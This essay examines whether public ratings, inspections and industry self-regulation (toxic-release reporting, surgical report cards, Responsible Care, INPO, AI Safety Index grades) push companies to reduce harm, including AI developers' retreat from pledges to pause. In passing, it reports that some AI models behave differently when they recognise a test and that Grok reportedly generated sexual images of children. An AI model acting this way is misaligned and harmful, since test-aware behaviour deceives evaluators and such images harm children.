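The United States has tried to publicise pollution using factories' own reports instead of inspections. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed a law that makes American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. The government publishes these reports in the Toxics Release Inventory.

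Monsanto, a large chemical company, promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%, before the US government had published its first national figures on toxic emissions. Those figures, the Toxics Release Inventory, came out in June 1989. James Hamilton found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was published. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases of the chemicals on the inventory's original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

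This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that polluters lose little beyond their legal penalties, because the loss was small. The average of $4.1 million is less than 2% of the $250 million that developers A and B each gained by cutting safety work, and much of it may have been expected legal costs. A small loss can still persuade a company to fix a leaking valve, and many factories had never counted their emissions, so they probably had plenty of cheap repairs to make.

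It is also unclear how much of the reported fall was real. No comparable figures exist from before the law, other environmental rules became stricter in the same years, and factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A factory also stops reporting a chemical once its use falls below a threshold, so any remaining releases of that chemical are left out of the total. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

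Scott de Marchi and Hamilton checked the inventory against government air monitors in 2006. For some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large drops that factories had reported. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had suspicious digit patterns, of the kind accountants use to detect invented numbers. Chatterji and Toffel used this inventory to measure the drop in emissions after KLD's poor ratings, so that finding warrants the same caution.

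### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Publishing accurate figures can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look bad for taking difficult cases. But surgeons can see risks that the adjustment leaves out.

Suppose the formula gives a patient a 5% risk of dying in surgery, but the surgeon thinks the risk is 15%. Operating would add 0.15 expected deaths to the surgeon's record but only 0.05 to the number the state allows for, so the surgeon's score would probably get worse. The surgeon can avoid this by turning the patient away, even if the patient's risk of dying without the operation is 30%, twice the risk with it.

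David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this in a 2003 study of elderly heart patients, comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states. They followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because studying only surgical patients would have left out the people whom surgeons turned away. After the report cards, surgeons did more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Spending rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Ho and colleagues summarise the study as concluding that hospitals reduced social welfare by selecting their patients.

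The study covers only the first few years of report cards, and better risk adjustment could reduce the problem. But in a 1996 survey, 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, so the statistics were probably not due to chance.

An AI developer could protect its score in similar ways. It could refuse to serve researchers who study dangerous viruses, since a leak from one of them would count against it, even if their work on vaccines would save many more lives. It could also skip the tests most likely to find something alarming. Restaurant inspections avoid these problems because inspectors choose what to check, and a restaurant can't improve its grade by turning away the customers most likely to get food poisoning.

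### What an inspector of AI would need

The restaurant and workplace inspectors had a legal right to enter, and they applied the same list of faults to everyone. In PROPER, an agency with authority over the factories also measured them against one public standard. The Toxics Release Inventory legally required companies to report their releases, but nobody checked the reports, so its results are the hardest to trust.

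The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some of the legal access that restaurant and workplace inspectors have. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand access to them, including their source code, but the Act does not require it to publish grades that would let customers compare developers. Elsewhere, outside testers mostly need the company's permission. Even Anthropic's commitment to evaluators is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it in a way that a restaurant subject to inspection could not.

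AI is further from having a measure that can be compared across companies. A fridge temperature means the same thing in every kitchen, but the result of testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon depends on how hard the testers try, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Various organisations grade AI companies, but largely on what the companies choose to publish. It would be easier to compare whether a company's security can keep out a professional team of hackers, or whether it finished its promised tests before releasing a model.

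Inspectors would also have to visit AI companies more often than restaurants. Los Angeles restaurants got about two visits a year, which is reasonable for a kitchen that changes slowly, but an AI company can release several models in that time.

Even good inspections only work if somebody responds to the results. Diners and factory workers were protecting themselves and could easily act on the information. AI researchers are scarce, so they have at least as much bargaining power as a union member, but they would mostly be protecting strangers. The pollution programmes suggest that publicity can reduce harm to strangers when the remedy is cheap, so an AI inspector could probably get companies to fix weak passwords and missing paperwork. None of these programmes shows that publicity alone would make a company give up a shortcut worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some didn't rely on publicity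 alone, since Los Angeles inspectors could also close restaurants and OSHA could fine employers.

Inspections could still make a reputational market much easier to run. A bet on whether inspectors will find a serious security failure at a company this year would settle quickly and avoid the attribution problem that Rutt raised. But traders as well as the company would then stand to gain or lose money from the inspector's verdict, and inspectors in Los Angeles were already distorting scores when only a restaurant's A grade was at stake.

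## Industries that police themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

Companies sometimes police themselves because a disaster at one has damaged the reputation of all. American chemical companies began doing so after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and nuclear operators did after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The chemical companies gave themselves a public badge backed by very few checks. The nuclear operators let experts inspect them and kept the results secret, which seems to have worked much better.

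### How companies come to share a reputation

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) treats a group's collective reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations, which outsiders can observe only imperfectly. Outsiders would ignore the group's reputation if they could see exactly how each member had behaved, and no member would gain by behaving well if they could see nothing. In most industries they can see some of what each company does, so customers and regulators judge a company partly by its own record and partly by the records of the other companies in its industry.

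Suppose an industry has 20 identical companies. Each can spend $10 million a year on safety work that prevents $50 million of expected damage to the industry's reputation, and all 20 would share that damage equally. The work is worth doing for the industry, but the company that pays for it gets back only $2.5 million. Each company therefore does better by free-riding, or leaving the work to others and sharing the benefit. In an industry of four companies, each would get back $12.5 million, so it would do the work out of self-interest.

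A group's bad reputation can also outlast the members who earned it. In the 1993 working paper of the same title, Tirole models employers who must decide whether to trust workers with important tasks, but who may not discover that a worker has cheated before. For one period, cheating becomes unusually profitable, and every worker who can be tempted cheats. Those workers now have a record of cheating, so they gain less from honesty and keep cheating. Employers can't tell innocent newcomers from these workers, so the newcomers may not benefit from honesty either. In this model, a brief crackdown doesn't restore trust, because that takes several honest periods.

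Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much chemical companies suffer from each other's accidents. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal itself, and tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the shares of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the launch of the industry's own programme five years later, it lowered them by about 1.1%. That is close to the 1% by which an average accident over the whole period lowered the shares of the company responsible. The pre-Bhopal figure is the least certain because few of the accidents happened before then.

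### Responsible Care: a badge without inspectors

King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash argues that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

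In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Its ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

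Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They then predicted how much each plant would emit, given its industry and number of employees, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported.

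Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, perhaps because they had the most to gain from membership. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared companies only with their own past, this difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left after 1990. Their data are therefore stronger evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise their progress even though non-members had improved at least as quickly.

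Comparing members with non-members is risky because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution might join for help and then improve slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to get around this problem by using factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant in question. One was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Another was the situation of its other plants. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but wouldn't directly make its plant in Louisiana cleaner.

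They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so this amounts to three to four years of lost progress. Dow might copy a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, but this can't explain the result because it would make members look cleaner than they should.

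The exact figure is less reliable than the direction. An earlier draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covered fewer plants and mostly found no difference in pollution per employee, with increases of 7% to 9% in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that members cut pollution faster on average.

The main evidence in the programme's favour comes from accident data. The same two economists estimated in a companion study that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A different method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, it would make sense for membership to reduce accidents but not pollution, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, hurts its workers and gets into the news, while routine emissions do none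 of these things.

Responsible Care also seems to have repaired the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company had a negligible effect on the others' share prices. The effect shrank when the accident was at a member company, and this protected members and non-members equally. They think openness was the reason, since members gave thousands of plant tours and helped each other respond quickly after accidents. If so, the programme made companies suffer less from each other's failures without making them pollute less, which would have weakened their reason to police one another. But if members were having fewer accidents, investors had good grounds for treating each accident as an isolated failure.

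### What outside certification added

Members could originally ask for a visit to verify their progress, but Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* reports that critics considered this an informal assessment by other industry members and local representatives. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported that the association was replacing the old codes with a management system and introducing third-party verification of a new security programme. From 2005, every member had to get certification from an outside auditor.

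Third-party certification should have fixed the most obvious flaw, but two studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

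These results can't rule out a small improvement. The most likely reason they don't show a large one is that auditors were certifying a management system. They could check that a company had targets, records and people responsible for them, but a plant could pass by setting modest targets and meeting them. AI companies could similarly get certificates for having a safety process, even one that allowed a lot of risk.

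Andrew King is more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argues that successful programmes need impartial checks as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation; certification supplied only the checks.

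### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

Within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained that an event at any plant would affect all the others, because "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees took the title of the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from this remark. The fear was realistic, since American regulators approved no new reactors for more than thirty years after the accident. Orders had been falling before it, however.

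The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* includes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO's) own account of its work. An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The larger reviews have usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who examine everything from maintenance to managers' attitudes and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. In 2025, INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments, including visits to other companies' plants. Inspectors from the industry can recognize good work, and they take what they learn back to their own companies.

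INPO gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. The chief executive hears the result in person, and members may not share INPO's reports outside the company or use them to gain a competitive advantage. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's ratings by name. The audience was tiny, but a chief executive probably cared most about the opinion of these people, and all of them stood to lose from a bad plant.

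INPO has several ways to increase the pressure:

- It can take a problem to the company's chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the company's membership.
- It gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together. The insurer checks them for problems that could affect a plant's cover, and a plant's rating can also affect its premiums.
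- If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the company hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

The NRC can shut a plant down, which harms its owner far more than any embarrassment would. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC by 2000, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

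The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure from INPO worked only with the regulator's power behind it. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much success. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988.

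### How much of the improvement was INPO's

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have averaged around 90% since the early 2000s. This figure mostly measures reliability, but a plant that runs without unexpected shutdowns is usually under better control. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, that safety systems work more reliably, and that far fewer plants now get low ratings. The ratings are the weakest evidence, because INPO awards them itself and its members' executives sit on its board.

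INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason such programmes are hard to evaluate in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few companies bought up many of the plants. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these two changes raised the plants' output by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns.

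In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place says that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit and names several other organisations that helped.

INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The damage had built up for years despite visits from INPO and the NRC. The following year, INPO started a programme of visits to look for such leaks.

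Even so, INPO probably did more for safety than Responsible Care did for pollution. Rees's detailed history shows utilities changing managers and procedures because of INPO, while the best studies of Responsible Care found no reduction in pollution that they could credit to it. The two programmes differed in almost everything except their origin:

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
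| Members | About 180 chemical companies | Every American nuclear operator |
| Who judged a member | The company itself | Visiting experts, some from other utilities |
| Who learned the result | The trade association | Other chief executives and the insurer |
| What a bad member risked | Expulsion, which never happened | Pressure on its board, dearer insurance, a report to the NRC |

The public saw more of Responsible Care than of INPO, but could not tell its good members from its bad ones. INPO's audience knew which plants were bad and could act on that knowledge. Secrecy probably helped, because a manager is more likely to admit a mistake to an engineer from another plant than to a newspaper. But secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust INPO, and that nobody could use its ratings to settle a public bet.

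INPO is also a rare case of companies pressuring each other over a danger that mainly threatened other people. Self-interest was reason enough, since another accident could have led the NRC to close their own plants.

### Whether AI companies share a reputation

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies as a group, although tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of AI companies.

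These results describe opinions of the whole industry, so they don't show whether people can tell companies apart. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries suggests that they can to some extent, since people trusted some AI products more than others. But ChatGPT was by far the best known, and people may trust the names they recognise. Neither survey shows whether the public knows which developers test their models carefully. The chemical industry's polls suggest that the first people to distinguish a company from its rivals will be those who deal with it directly, which in AI would mean business customers and engineers.

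Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, so if most people can't tell the companies apart, each bears a large share of any harm to the industry's reputation. In the earlier example, this was enough to make companies take care when there were four, but not when there were 20. The incentive is much weaker if being careless also lets a company beat its rivals.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do to a member

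The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI has to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes safety advice and supports research. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about weaknesses in their models and threats from people who misuse them. This resembles the part of INPO's work that spreads lessons from one plant to the others.

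The Forum has little of INPO's power to discipline. It has no inspectors with a right to enter members' offices, gives members no ratings, and can't delay the release of a model. It could presumably expel a company, but the company could still buy chips, raise money and sell its products. A developer can also benefit from whatever the Forum does for the industry's reputation without joining. The Forum's first six members included neither xAI nor any Chinese company.

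A body like INPO would be harder to set up in AI than it was in nuclear power. When INPO began, most utilities had regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers study their models. Independent inspectors could solve this problem, and Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators suggests that it can be overcome.

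No American agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so AI companies have less reason than reactor operators to fear that one company's accident will shut down the rest. The European Commission comes closest to such a regulator, since it can fine developers and restrict the sale of a dangerous model in the EU.

But some of the Forum's members do have power over others. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, and Microsoft supplies OpenAI. These suppliers understand the technology, and in Rönn's terms they are governance nodes, because a developer would struggle to train its next model without them. An inspection report sent to them would reach a small expert audience much like INPO's. But they also own shares in the developers they supply, so they would lose money by turning one away, both as its supplier and as its shareholder.

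## Grades for AI companies, and the pledges they weakened

The Frontier Model Forum does not rate its members, but outsiders have graded AI companies since 2023. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Nobody bets on these grades, but they are the closest thing AI developers have to a public reputational score. Since the grades began, companies have published more about their safety work, but the leading ones have weakened their most demanding promise.

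### How the Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of the Index since 2024. Competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and the institute hopes to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

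| Domain | Indicators | Example | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | 9 | Response to serious incidents | B− (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger safeguards | B− (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
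| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing how a model should behave | B+ (Anthropic) |

The Institute's staff gathered evidence until June 3, 2026, mostly from companies' own documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the domains they knew about. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

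Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. With equal weights, each safety-framework indicator would count for about 4% of the overall grade and each information-sharing indicator for less than 2%.

Companies control most of the evidence used to grade them. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what they report and often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing what it already does. The Institute doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely reveal this.

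The grades also partly reflect the Institute's own priorities. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the Institute organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes the French developer Mistral, which came last. Mistral releases its models for others to modify and run, and argues that the Index penalises this approach even though customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

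### The grades since 2024

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
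| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Anthropic has come first every time, and no company has scored above a C+. Letter grades exaggerate some differences. For example, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in 2026 because a 0.03-point drop put it below the 2.3 cutoff.

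Some of the larger score changes are also weak evidence that the companies themselves changed. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then more than halved, and companies rarely change that fast. The Institute used 42 indicators in 2024, 33 in the next edition, then 35 and 37, and the panel of reviewers has changed too. The two newest indicators cover serious incidents and military use, so a company could lose points in 2026 for conduct that earlier reviewers weren't asked to grade.

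xAI's fall probably reflects more than a change of method. It failed to answer the survey for the first time, and reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children. They also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

### What companies did after a poor grade

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it, whereas few were interested at first. The Index clearly caused that change, since the survey was created for it, but answering takes little effort and raises a company's grade.

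Other improvements have several possible causes:

- OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before the first edition of the Index came out. Journalists had revealed that May that departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. The press deserves the credit here, not the grade.
- The Summer 2025 edition recommended that Anthropic publish its whistleblowing policy too, and Anthropic did so within a year. This is the best case for the Index. However, campaigners were asking for the same thing, and California passed a law, SB 53, that has required large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers since January 2026.
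- xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, a month after it got a D. It had promised other governments and companies in 2024 that it would do so by February 2025, and later missed a deadline of its own in May. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI also took effect that August.
- Meta published a more detailed framework in April 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. The Institute itself links the new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

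The grades may have added some pressure in the last three cases, but a law or an earlier promise could explain each equally well. All four changes also consisted of publishing a document, which a company can do without following it. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Much of the expensive safety work remains undone. According to the reviewers, no company had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost no company's safety evaluations had been independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using one model widely for some time before some outside testing of it finished.

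### Two other scorecards

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. They gave a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it disclosed, such as where its training data came from and how much energy it used. Ten developers averaged 37 points. When the researchers repeated the exercise in May 2024, they asked developers to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Developers disclosed about 17 things each that had not been public, which is good evidence that a scorecard can get companies to reveal information.

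After the earlier improvement, the average dropped to about 40 by December 2025, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. The averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers had introduced stricter indicators and added companies, but the researchers also concluded that the industry had become less open. It seems easier to get companies to disclose something once than to keep them disclosing it as their models become more valuable.

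The French nonprofit SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute had ranked the same five companies that month. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.7, higher than the average correlation of 0.54 between ESG ratings, but five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. The scorecards also share some methods, since the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks.

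A later study by SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%. Companies that compete only to match their best rivals could therefore all improve and still fall well short of what SaferAI considers adequate.

In October 2024, SaferAI also cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because Anthropic had weakened its policy by replacing some specific commitments with more general ones. Anthropic made much larger changes sixteen months later, so the lower rating evidently didn't deter it.

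### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including pledges to test their models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

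A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and the researchers could count only what was public. But customers and investors also see only what is public.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made commitments that were easier to check, and four more companies joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that twelve AI companies had published such frameworks as of March 2026. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the commitments but had not published frameworks when the Institute finished collecting evidence in June.

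The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. This promise is far harder to keep than one to publish a document, and the leading companies have since retreated from it.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorts AI models into levels by how dangerous their abilities are, and the first version set out the security and testing that each level required. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' abilities outran those safeguards.

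Anthropic also ruled out using its competitors as an excuse. It wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom.

Over the next two and a half years, Anthropic made the promise increasingly dependent on what its rivals did:

| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready |
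|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Pause, but possibly lower the required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Promise to delay only if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures |

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the words "we will pause training". Anthropic put the exception for reckless rivals in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more open about the limits. It recommends strict standards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

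The 2026 version keeps the promise to delay where delaying would hurt Anthropic least. A company with a large lead can wait without losing it, and a company whose rivals are equally careful risks less by being careful itself. The policy no longer covers a close race against careless rivals, which was the situation of developers A and B and is where a binding promise would do the most good.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite:

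- The danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and by the time a longer laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available.
- Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned against regulation.
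- The strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

All three rest on the argument that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

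This argument is reasonable and may be right about what would make the world safer. But Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023, when it rejected this excuse in its footnote. The main change by 2026 was that the promise had become harder to keep. Anthropic had met the previous level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected to have to choose between pausing and breaking the promise.

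Ambiguous thresholds are a problem for a reputational market too, because a bet on whether Anthropic will train a model past its danger threshold would be very hard to settle if Anthropic's own scientists can't tell where the threshold is. Williams and Freund note that the old policy also discouraged the company from finding out, because declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

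### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had introduced a similar condition ten months earlier. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". Safeguards had to bring any higher risk down to that level before release, whatever other companies were doing. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

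OpenAI's reason was also competition, but it attached conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The framework still calls for halting development at its highest level of danger until safeguards are ready. OpenAI's written policy therefore retains more of its original promise than Anthropic's does, though OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

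Reviewers for the Safety Index found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the commitment to pause that appeared in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer observed that all these frameworks allow a company to apply its rules less strictly if its competitors don't apply similar ones. One reckless developer can therefore give every other company grounds to relax its rules, and each company decides for itself whether a rival has been reckless enough to justify doing so.

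### What the retreat cost

Dropping the pledge barely lowered Anthropic's overall score in the Safety Index, which fell from 2.67 to 2.66. One reviewer wrote that dropping it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade, a B−.

Averaging is part of the explanation, because good marks in one area can hide a serious failing in another, as they can in Rönn's proposed sum. Safety frameworks are one of six domains, so even an F there would have lowered Anthropic's overall score by only about half a point, leaving it with a C, just behind OpenAI. OpenAI's score rose from 1.32 to 2.10 between the editions before and after the company added its own exception.

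People who had trusted the pledge reacted more strongly. Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In a discussion of the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The critic had doubted an earlier, vaguer promise, and the employees had offered this policy as the one to hold Anthropic to.

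Such distrust could eventually make it harder to hire safety researchers, or to persuade rivals that a promise is sincere. There is little sign that either company lost customers or money because of it. No major customer or investor publicly left Anthropic over the change, and nine months later people were betting that it would be worth more than $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in the six months after its revision. These figures mostly reflect demand for AI, so they can't rule out a small penalty. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also peaked in the same week as its new policy, which makes the policy's effect on customers even harder to isolate.

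### Did public grades fail?

A pessimist would conclude that public grades can't make a company keep an expensive promise. The three highest-ranked companies all weakened their promises, as did Meta, the fourth, and none lost much by it. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

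Russell's description is slightly harsher than Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But Williams and Freund note that it could now publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and still release the model. They argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn far more public scrutiny under the old policy. In the earlier inequality, a clear written promise increases *p*, because outsiders can easily spot a broken rule, and *L*, because breaking a promise looks worse than ordinary carelessness. Rewriting the promise lowers both before any violation occurs.

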